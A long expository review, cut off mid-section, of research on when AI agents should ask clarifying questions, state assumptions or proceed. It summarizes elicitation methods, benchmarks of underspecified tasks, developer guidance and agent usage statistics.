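When an assistant has no reliable probability such as 0.7, it can use a method from *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) that needs only upper and lower limits on how much the user values each outcome. If the user's preferences are *r*, the regret of a plan *f* is the value of the best plan minus the value of *f*: R(*f*, *r*) = max over *g* of V(*g*, *r*) − V(*f*, *r*), where *g* ranges over all possible plans. The system finds the largest regret each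 plan could have under any preferences still possible, then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose that keeping the incomplete survey rows is worth 10 points and that dropping them is worth somewhere between 0 and 12. If the assistant keeps the rows, the user can lose at most 2 points. If it drops them, the user can lose up to 10. The assistant should therefore plan to keep them, and it can ask whether dropping them is worth at least 6, the midpoint of that range. If the user says no, keeping them must be better and the assistant can stop asking, even though it still doesn't know exactly what dropping them is worth.

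Regan and Boutilier's questions take this yes-or-no form, and each answer halves the possible range of one value. Their best rule for choosing which value to ask about multiplies the uncertainty in each value by how much that value matters, either to the current plan or to the alternative that would make the user most regret the current plan.

They tested the rule on 20 random planning problems, each with 50 unknown values and a simulated user. On average, it took fewer than 100 questions to find a plan that was certain to be the best, with about 68% of the original uncertainty remaining. A rule that always asked about the most uncertain value left only about 16% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between servers, the first rule asked about only 12% of the 900 unknown values.

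Bringing regret close to zero on the larger problem still took about 200 questions, far more than most people would answer. The method also needs a complete list of actions and outcomes, so it cannot reveal a choice missing from that list. The lesson for an assistant is to ignore uncertainty that does not affect its plans.

### Asking permission for side effects

A planner can work out some of that list itself. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of an agent's surroundings into free, locked and unknown. The agent may change free features but not locked ones. It does not know whether the user minds changes to unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user gives permission.

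In their example, a robot has to reach a switch and turn it off. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door and, in some cases, moving one of two boxes that may contain something fragile. The planner finds its questions as follows:

1. It plans as if it could change every unknown feature. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of possible questions.
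2. It plans again with the carpet locked. The best plan now moves a box and opens a door, so both go on the list.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of listed features locked, until no new plan adds anything to the list. This adds the other box.
4. It picks a limited number of features to ask about, choosing the set with the smallest maximum regret.

The room also contains a third box and another door, but the robot never asks about them because none of its best plans would change them. In simulations, choosing questions this way helped most when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

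The survey assistant could similarly list everything its possible cleaning plans would change. It might ask before deleting rows or overwriting the original file, but it wouldn't need to ask about the comments column if no plan changed it.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings, including the fact that walking on a carpet dirties the carpet. The survey assistant would similarly need to recognize that "cleaning" changes which customers count. The 2018 method also assumes that the agent already knows one safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) drops that assumption. Its agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

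*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that initially assumes its actions have no harmful side effects. The robot groups similar situations, then asks more about the groups where recent feedback most contradicted its predictions. It also chooses how to ask, such as requesting approval or a correction, by weighing what it expects to learn against the user's effort. This worked in four simulated settings. However, the robot can learn that breaking a vase is worse on a hard floor than on carpet only if its description of the room includes vases and floors.

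### Letting a language model write the questions

Language models can write questions without a complete formal model of the task. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin et al., 2023) introduced this approach as generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Earlier systems that chose their own questions typically asked people to label examples from a fixed collection. With GATE, a language model uses the conversation so far to write the question it predicts will be most informative.

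The researchers recruited 388 people and used GPT-4 in three areas: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings look like valid email addresses. Some participants spent up to five minutes writing down their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering the model's questions, which took one of three forms:

- **Edge cases**, such as whether to accept a particular unusual email address.
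- **Yes-or-no questions**, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health.
- **Open-ended questions**, such as what the person does in their free time and why.

Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had written or answered. The model's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three areas, though not statistically significantly in the bread task. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description.

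The study also shows that people can overestimate how completely they have described their preferences. Participants who described their taste in articles first rated their coverage of it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An assistant that asked this person for a rule would have received a clear but wrong answer, which it could have corrected by showing them the ".edu" address.

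The groups were small, with 19 to 31 people for each method in each area, and GPT-4 is long out of date. The researchers also told the model what kind of preference to ask about, whereas the survey assistant would first have to realize that its handling of missing ages was worth asking about.

### Finding preferences the user has not mentioned

Later tests show that models' success at uncovering hidden information depends heavily on the subject. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), a model had to discover facts that a simulated user would reveal only if asked. Success ranged from 32% to 98% across games, advice and summaries. When the user had three hidden preferences, models satisfied all of them in about 90% of medical conversations but only 20% to 50% of shopping ones.

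Starting with broad questions helped. In one case, a user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B moved quickly to regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

Asking the right question was often not enough, because the models' most common errors came after they had discovered a preference, when they ignored it, contradicted it, or applied only part of it. The four models in the study were small or are now old, so current assistants probably do better. GPT-4o simulated the users, so the results also may not apply to people who are unsure what they want.

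### Checking whether the answer would change the result

A model can easily produce dozens of plausible questions, most of them unnecessary. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, filter them by testing whether different answers lead to different programs. Their method has four stages:

1. **Generate questions.** A model proposes questions about a programming request, each with two plausible answers. It works in rounds, merging duplicates, and stops after two rounds produce nothing new or it reaches a set limit.
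2. **Remove the obvious failures.** It discards questions that do not concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. In the second case, it has to cite the text that settles the matter.
3. **Try both answers.** It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, for at least one input, most programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
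4. **Ask one at a time.** After each reply, it reconsiders which questions remain useful. It asks at most five.

Requiring agreement within each group helps separate real differences from programming mistakes. Fang and colleagues tested the method with four models on 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete request came with a list of questions that an assistant should ask.

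| How the assistant chose its questions | Share of its questions that matched the list | Share of the list it covered |
|---|---|---|
| The model decided for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| A second model reviewed that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| It looked for disagreement among programs written from the same request | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed 62% of the listed questions. When GPT-5.5 chose its own questions, 59% of them were on the list, but they covered only 15% of it. Users therefore cannot assume that an assistant has found all the important choices because it asks a few sensible questions.

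The behavior test also removes some good questions. With GPT-5-mini, leaving the test out raised coverage from 34.6% to 38.9%, although the share of questions that matched the list fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. Different programs can give identical outputs because the test inputs do not expose the difference. In the survey example, two cleaning scripts would agree on any test file with no missing ages. The assistant should run them on the real file, where they would give 7.0 and 8.0 for the North.

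This kind of test is practical when the work is quick to repeat. An assistant can calculate a mean twice in seconds, but it cannot send two versions of an email to see which gets a better response. The test also shows only that an answer would change the result, not that the user would care. For example, two programs that round differently would pass the test even if the difference didn't matter to the user.

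### Asking for something the user can supply

A question about an important choice still fails if the user cannot answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both which information matters and whether users can provide it, using bug reports that a coding agent had to resolve. They had GPT-5 remove different kinds of information from the reports and measured how often the agent still succeeded. Across 700 incomplete reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

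Information about the error, such as an error message, was most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to make the fix. A description of the correct behavior mattered less, perhaps because an error message can point the agent to the faulty code. This order is tentative because the estimates overlapped.

The researchers then compared questions the full report could answer with questions it could not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do.

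| Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
|---|---|
| Share the error trace | What order do the internal components run in? |
| Which version of Python are you using? | What is the best version? |
| Run this test and share the output | What would happen if you restructured the code? |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train a small model. They rewarded it for asking answerable questions about influential kinds of information, and for not repeating itself or asking for details already in the report. They then gave the answers to the coding agent and measured its success on 250 incomplete reports.

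| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Trained without the reward for influential information | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| No questions, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the information the agent receives, but the evidence is mixed. Without the reward for answerable questions, success dropped sharply, yet the share of answerable questions fell only from about 37% to 34%, so something else about the questions probably changed as well.

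GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. A real user might know less than the report contains, or might be able to find out more. The ranking of useful information is specific to fixing software, but the advice about wording should apply more widely. Few users could answer "Are the ages missing at random?", but many could answer "Was the age question on the last page of the survey?" The assistant can then judge whether unhappy customers may have quit before reaching it.

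### Questions that pay off in later tasks

Some questions are not worth asking for a single task but are worthwhile if the user will need the answer again. Suppose the survey assistant is 95% sure that it should keep customers without ages. The answer is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per survey, less than the 1 point lost by asking, so an assistant that considered each survey separately would never ask. But if the user runs the same survey every quarter and the assistant saves the answer as a standing rule, the answer is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 points over a year, and asking once would leave the user 1 point ahead.

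*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding which preferences to ask about. If knowing a preference improves each relevant task by *g* and the burden of asking is *C*, the question is worthwhile when the user is likely to have more than *C*/*g* such tasks. The agent picks candidate preferences from a catalogue and estimates how often each kind of task will come up. It then solves sample tasks with and without each possible answer, adds up the expected gains, and subtracts the user's effort and loss of privacy.

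They tested it on 180 simulated users, each with ten tasks such as booking flights or arranging meetings.

| What the agent asked about | Total benefit after costs |
|---|---|
| Everything it did not know | 4.92 |
| Whatever a language model considered most worth knowing | 5.63 |
| Nothing | 6.29 |
| Preferences worth asking about for the current task alone | 6.66 |
| Preferences worth asking about across future tasks | 6.76 |

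Asking nothing was better than letting a language model choose the questions that sounded most important, because the model asked each user about 11 questions and most of the answers were never useful. Considering future tasks was slightly better overall than considering only the current one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The benefit was clearer over 20 tasks. About a third of the preferences worth learning were worth it only because the agent could reuse them. An agent that considered one task at a time learned 5% of these, while the agent that looked ahead learned 80%. A planner that knew the user's answers and future tasks in advance learned only 45% but gained more from them, which suggests that Wang and colleagues' method still asks too many questions.

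The simulation penalized the agent for every question, but the penalties were invented, and real users may find a fourth question much more annoying than the first. The agent also had a complete list of 27 possible preferences. It could work out which ones were worth asking about, but it could not discover a preference missing from the list.

### Questions that show what the assistant has learned

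Users also learn from the questions an assistant asks. They may reasonably assume that it is unsure about whatever it asks and has understood the rest. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) looks at how a robot could choose questions that give people an accurate impression of what it has learned.

Their example is a robot arm that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. It shows the user two movements and asks which is better. The question that teaches it most about height might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes correctly with a high one that does not stack them at all. The user would choose the low one, but might also conclude that the robot still has not learned where the dishes go. A better question would compare two movements that both stack the dishes correctly, one carrying them low and the other carrying them high.

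The robot finds such questions by maximizing *I* + λ*B*, where *I* is how much it expects to learn from the answer and *B* is how strongly the question should lead the user to a correct view of what the robot knows. The designer sets λ according to how much the user's understanding matters. As the robot learns, *I* shrinks toward zero, so it increasingly chooses questions that show the user what it has learned.

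In an online study, 50 people watched videos of questions chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned. They correctly judged which of three preferences it was unsure about, which shows that people can infer this from questions, at least with only three preferences to track. In simulations and in-person studies, robots that chose questions both to learn and to reveal what they had learned were about as quick to learn as robots that chose questions only to learn.

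An assistant that uses language can state what it has understood. In the survey example, it could write: "I'm correcting misspelled region names and removing duplicate responses. A hundred Northern customers gave a score but no age. Should I count them?" The user can answer the question and also object to something the assistant had not thought to ask about. They might point out that two people in the same household can send identical responses, so the "duplicates" may be different customers.

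## Deciding whether to ask, state an assumption or proceed

An assistant that has found an important choice can sometimes state an assumption and keep working instead of stopping to ask. This spares the user an interruption, but it helps only if the user reads the assumption and, if it is wrong, corrects it in time.

To compare the options, let *p* again be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, *G* the value of a right choice and *c* the inconvenience of a question. Let *s* be the effort of reading a stated assumption, *q* the chance that the user catches a wrong one in time, and *k* the cost of correcting it. The expected losses are:

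- **Proceeding silently:** (1 − *p*)*G*, if the user never notices the choice.
- **Asking:** *c*, if the user knows the answer.
- **Stating an assumption:** *s* + (1 − *p*)[*qk* + (1 − *q*)*G*].

For the 100 customers without ages, *p* was 0.7, *G* was 10 and *c* was 1. These figures and the others below are invented, and *s* is 0.2 throughout.

| Situation | Loss from proceeding silently | Loss from stating an assumption | Loss from asking |
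|---|---|---|---|
| The user reads the reply before using the results (*q* = 0.8, *k* = 0.5) | 3.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| The user only skims the reply (*q* = 0.5, *k* = 0.5) | 3.00 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| The results go straight to a manager (*q* = 0.8, *k* = 8) | 3.00 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| The user is in meetings all day, so a question costs 4 (*q* = 0.8, *k* = 0.5) | 3.00 | 0.92 | 4.00 |
| The choice is about column widths (*p* = 0.5, *G* = 0.5, *q* = 0.8, *k* = 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

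Stating an assumption works well when a mistake is easy to fix and the user will probably see the note. A note about column widths is not worth the time it takes to read. Proceeding silently can also be better when the assistant is very confident. If it were 99% sure about the missing ages, the loss from saying nothing would fall to 0.10, less than the 0.22 from stating the assumption to a user who reads the reply.

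Sometimes the assistant can avoid guessing altogether, because the answer is in a file it can open. It should check there first.

| Situation | What the assistant should do | In the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Available files or tools can settle the choice | Look it up | Open the survey form to see whether the age question came last |
| The user would accept any reasonable option | Proceed silently | Choose the column widths |
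| A wrong guess would matter, but the user will see a note in time to correct it cheaply | State the assumption and continue | Keep the 100 customers and mention them at the top of the reply |
| A wrong guess would matter, and a correction would be late or expensive | Ask first | Ask about the 100 customers before emailing the results to a manager |
| The assistant needs an answer, but the user is away | Do the work that it can undo, then wait | Prepare the table but do not send it |

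Being able to undo a step helps only if the user knows to undo it. If the assistant deletes rows from a copy of the survey file, the user can restore them in seconds, but won't do so if they never learn about the deletion.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules recommend both questions and stated assumptions, but they leave a lot to the model's judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such misunderstandings, a model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

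An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines have the lowest authority of any instruction in the Spec, and a model can set one aside because of the context, even if the user has not told it to.

OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible steps, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones. The notes for the August 2026 update mention new guidance on false premises and on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to the advice on clarifying questions.

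In its constitution, Anthropic expects Claude to respect the "background desiderata" that users rarely mention, which often means acting on an unstated wish without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Both practices depend on the model recognizing that a request is ambiguous.

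### Research agents often miss the gap

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) present UNDERSPEC-DR, a test of whether research agents recognize incomplete questions. These agents search for documents over many steps and write long reports with citations.

Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu in their own work for two weeks. Whenever an answer fell short, they revised the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first.

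| What the first question lacked | Share of the 176 pairs |
|---|---|
| Scope, such as a period, place or population | 45% |
| Precise terminology | 37% |
| Preferences about the answer, such as criteria or format | 33% |

About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one kind of information. The figures do not show how often people's first questions are incomplete, because participants shared only questions that needed revision. Participants had also read at least one answer before revising, so some additions may be triggered preferences.

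Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. The model deleted limits on scope, replaced technical terms with generic ones, deleted preferences, or did all three. Two of the researchers checked the resulting 1,922 incomplete questions by hand. When the team applied the method to the participants' final questions, GPT-4o could barely distinguish the results from the participants' real first questions, with 58% accuracy in one test and 54% in another.

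Three agents (DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools) answered the complete and incomplete versions of each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each answer met the needs expressed in the complete version. The table shows the results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, when all three kinds of information were missing.

| Agent | Score with complete question | Score with incomplete question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
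|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0% | 21.5% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Scores on the other two benchmarks fell less, by 26% to 53% of their original level. Removing only the scope or only the terminology also lowered most scores significantly, while removing preferences usually had a smaller effect. In the survey example, a rule about which customers count would be part of the scope.

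Some of this decline was inevitable, because the researchers judged every answer against details that the agent never saw. The full version of one question asked about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. That could be a good answer to the shorter question. But in another case, replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" did no harm, because the agent discussed the right materials anyway.

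A user could check every citation and still overlook that the report answered a different question. Wen and colleagues measured how often a cited document supported the claim attached to it, for two of the agents on two benchmarks. When all three kinds of information were missing, the rate went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant.

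More of the agents' search terms also came from outside the user's question and the documents already found, which suggests that the agents filled the gap with assumptions from their training. They retrieved more new documents but did not use them more in later searches.

The agents sometimes noticed the gap. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption for 51% of the questions that lacked all three kinds of information. The agents may also have recognized some gaps without mentioning them. Su and Cardie's *Knowing but not showing* (2026), whose method Wen and colleagues adapted, concludes that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. If so, getting models to mention gaps may be easier than teaching them to find gaps.

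### Do stated assumptions make answers worse?

Wen and colleagues also found that, for three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that didn't acknowledge the missing information. Taken at face value, this suggests that assistants should not state their assumptions.

The researchers suggest another explanation, which is that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious. This could produce the result even if stating an assumption had no effect. Suppose that 100 questions have a minor gap that lowers an answer's score by 10 points, and another 100 have a serious gap that lowers it by 50. The agent states an assumption for 10 of the minor gaps and 60 of the serious ones. Answers with stated assumptions would lose an average of (10 × 10 + 60 × 50) / 70 ≈ 44 points, and the rest would lose (90 × 10 + 40 × 50) / 130 ≈ 22.

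Wen and colleagues combined all the agents and benchmarks for this comparison, so the mix of benchmarks could also have distorted it. However, the mix alone should probably have made the answers with a stated assumption lose less, because scores fell most on ResearchQA. Among the questions that lacked all three kinds of information, ResearchQA accounted for only 37% of the answers with a stated assumption, compared with about 59% of those in which the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap.

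Differences between individual questions are therefore a more likely explanation, but the study did not measure how hard each gap was to fill. A better test would give an agent the same incomplete question many times, tell it to state its assumptions in a random half of the runs, and compare the scores.

Even that test would not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a user can read "I assumed you meant bleeding in the lungs" and correct it. The scores cover only the agent's first report, before any correction, so the comparison does not show that stating assumptions does harm. Because it does show that an agent's assumption is often wrong, the user needs to see the assumption early, ideally before the agent spends an hour on the report.

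### When an answer comes too late

How long an assistant can safely wait before asking depends on what it needs to know. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a quarterly report before realizing the user meant fiscal quarters.

To test timing, the researchers gave four models 84 tasks with incomplete instructions, in more than 6,000 runs. They supplied the missing information partway through, after a set percentage of the steps the agent usually took with complete instructions. The agents could not ask questions. The researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows results from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair.

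| What was missing | Complete from the start | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (MCP-Atlas) | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source (MCP-Atlas) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal (SWE-Bench Pro) | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source (SWE-Bench Pro) | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Rule or threshold (SWE-Bench Pro) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

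On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the steps was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it after 70% no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal, the data source or a rule at 90% still did much better than agents that never learned it, so the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none is too strong.

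The exact percentages are uncertain because each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. The 100% figure, for example, would imply that agents benefited from getting the data source late, which is very unlikely. On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, the tasks were so hard that timing made little difference.

Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, when the missing information arrived 90% of the way through a run, 21.7% of the steps taken before then did not appear in runs with complete instructions. When it arrived 10% of the way through, the share was zero. Some of the extra steps may have been useful exploration, so these figures are an upper limit on the waste.

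In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models, all now out of date, ask questions in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On MCP-Atlas, a question about the goal would have been of little use that late in a session.

An assistant should therefore confirm the goal before it starts work. It cannot ask about everything then, because the survey assistant, for example, learns about the missing ages only when it opens the file. But it can open the file and count the blanks in each column before changing anything, so most questions about the data come up in the first few steps.

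### How many questions are enough

Gulati and colleagues took their tasks from a larger collection in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Pu and colleagues made the collection by removing one or two pieces of information from complete tasks, then ran agents on each incomplete version to see how much the missing information mattered. Of the 285 tasks they kept, the agents failed 121 every time, had varying results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in 70. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so it does not show how common each kind of task is in real work.

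Agents could then ask a simulated user questions, but it answered only those about the missing information. On the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, being able to ask questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%, compared with 100% when it had complete instructions.

Models that asked more often did not always gain more. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, but it had already solved 79% of the tasks without help. On MCP-Atlas, both models gained 32 points, although GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Sonnet in 73%.

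Pu and colleagues also changed the information Sonnet 4.5 had about the user's time and counted the questions it asked in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. They measured progress by the share of each task's intermediate goals that the agent reached.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
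| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points of progress, while the next 80 added only 2.3. A user who tells an assistant not to ask questions should therefore expect worse results, but inviting it to ask about everything brings little further benefit. The agent asked most often about tasks it could not complete without help, and least often about tasks where it could infer the missing information.

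A model that reviewed the questions found quality problems in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included a question, and in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The most common problem across the models was combining several questions into one. The survey assistant should ask about the missing ages and the duplicate responses separately, because a user who replies "yes, that's fine" to both may have considered only one.

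Vague instructions, such as "clean the data", can be harder for agents to handle than missing ones. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas omitting the detail entirely sometimes prompted them to ask.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

In Anthropic's study of about 500,000 sessions of ordinary use, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic JS, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

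These figures are much higher than the 3% that Baumann and colleagues found for questions from the same agent. They are hard to compare with it, because the 3% covers tasks of every difficulty and comes from developers who shared their logs of public projects.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
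| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The most common reason Claude Code stops is a choice between approaches, well ahead of unclear requests. But the data cannot show how many choices it made without stopping. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

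The study also suggests that users may miss assumptions that an agent states while it works. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still paying attention. But a user who has stepped away will not see a message like "I'm dropping incomplete rows" when it appears. An assistant working alone should repeat its important assumptions where the user will look when they return.

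Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers. An assistant that always asked before such actions would therefore add few interruptions. This rule would not require it to ask before deleting the survey rows from a copy, since that is reversible.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

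Developers can also train a model to judge when a question is worth asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring what difference each question makes. Suppose an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive would help it choose, but asking which airline they prefer would not, even though the answer would reveal something about them.

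The method works as follows:

1. Stop a practice conversation at a point where the agent could ask a question, and list the possible questions.
2. Continue from that point several times with one of the questions and its answer added, and several times without it. The simulated user's goal stays the same.
3. Subtract the average result without the question from the average result with it. The difference is the value of the question.
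4. Use these values to train a small predictor, and use the results of the conversations to train the agent itself.
5. Repeat with the improved agent, because the value of a question changes as the agent learns.

In the survey example, asking about the missing ages raised the average result from 7 points to 9. If training then made the agent 95% likely to keep the right customers on its own, runs without the question would average 9.5. Asking would then lower the average by half a point, so the agent should stop asking.

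After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, as long as that value is above zero. If no question on the list has a value above zero, the predictor stops intervening and the agent continues, though it may still ask questions of its own. Huang and colleagues tested this method on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning, the agent's success rate rose from 26.7% before training to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative method. In several other settings, the lead was only a point or two. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked, which supports remeasuring the value of questions as the agent improves.

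Like the planning methods described earlier, the predictor can choose only from the list it is given. The method also needs many runs from the same point with the same goal, which is practical with simulated users but hard to arrange with real ones. Even after training, the agent gave a correct final answer 48.4% of the time on one set of requests with missing information, and resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of cases.

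## Showing options that bring out new preferences

A clarifying question helps only if the user has an answer. Someone booking a flight may not think about checked luggage until the assistant mentions a fare that includes it. *ACCORD* (2026) tests whether agents can satisfy triggered preferences like this, and three other kinds, in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. A language model plays the user and follows a different rule for each kind of preference.

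| Kind of preference | Example | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | Shoe size | Reveals it when the agent asks about it |
| Flexible | Protein powder without genetically modified ingredients | Admits to being flexible only after the agent reports difficulty |
| Unachievable | Strawberry flavor, which is not available | Accepts vanilla only after the agent says there is no strawberry |
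| Triggered | Running shoes with a carbon-fiber plate | Reveals it only after the agent mentions that exact feature |

The five models tested on the benchmark are all older than today's best. The table shows how well the agents' purchases and bookings met two of these kinds of preference, where 1 is a perfect score. It covers only runs in which the agent finished the task.

| Model | Shopping: unstated requirements | Shopping: triggered | Travel: unstated requirements | Travel: triggered |
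|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

In shopping, the agents did far worse on triggered preferences than on those they could learn by asking directly. But the 100 shopping scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences, and the simulated user is strict about revealing them. In one scenario, the shopper wants a tub of exactly 19 servings but deflects any general question about size, where a real person might say "a small one". Checks of the shopping conversations also found that the simulated user revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the cases where it should have.

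The travel scores are closer together, perhaps because an agent can satisfy a triggered preference by luck. Each booking has only about 14 options, and one of them satisfies everything the traveler wants. An agent that chooses that option for other reasons also satisfies the triggered preference, without mentioning it.

A second prompt required the models to state, before each step, whether they were unsure about a relevant preference. If unsure, they had to message the user; otherwise, they had to continue with the task. But a model is unlikely to state that it is unsure about luggage if luggage has not come up, and the prompt did not consistently improve results. GPT-5.1's score on triggered preferences in shopping rose from 0.18 to 0.30, but Claude's did not change, and Llama asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

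### Choosing an option that will prompt a reaction

Designers of product search tools worked on this problem long before language models. In a method called example-critiquing, a program shows a few options and the user criticizes them, for example by saying that one is too far from the university. The program adds each criticism to a list of preferences and searches again.

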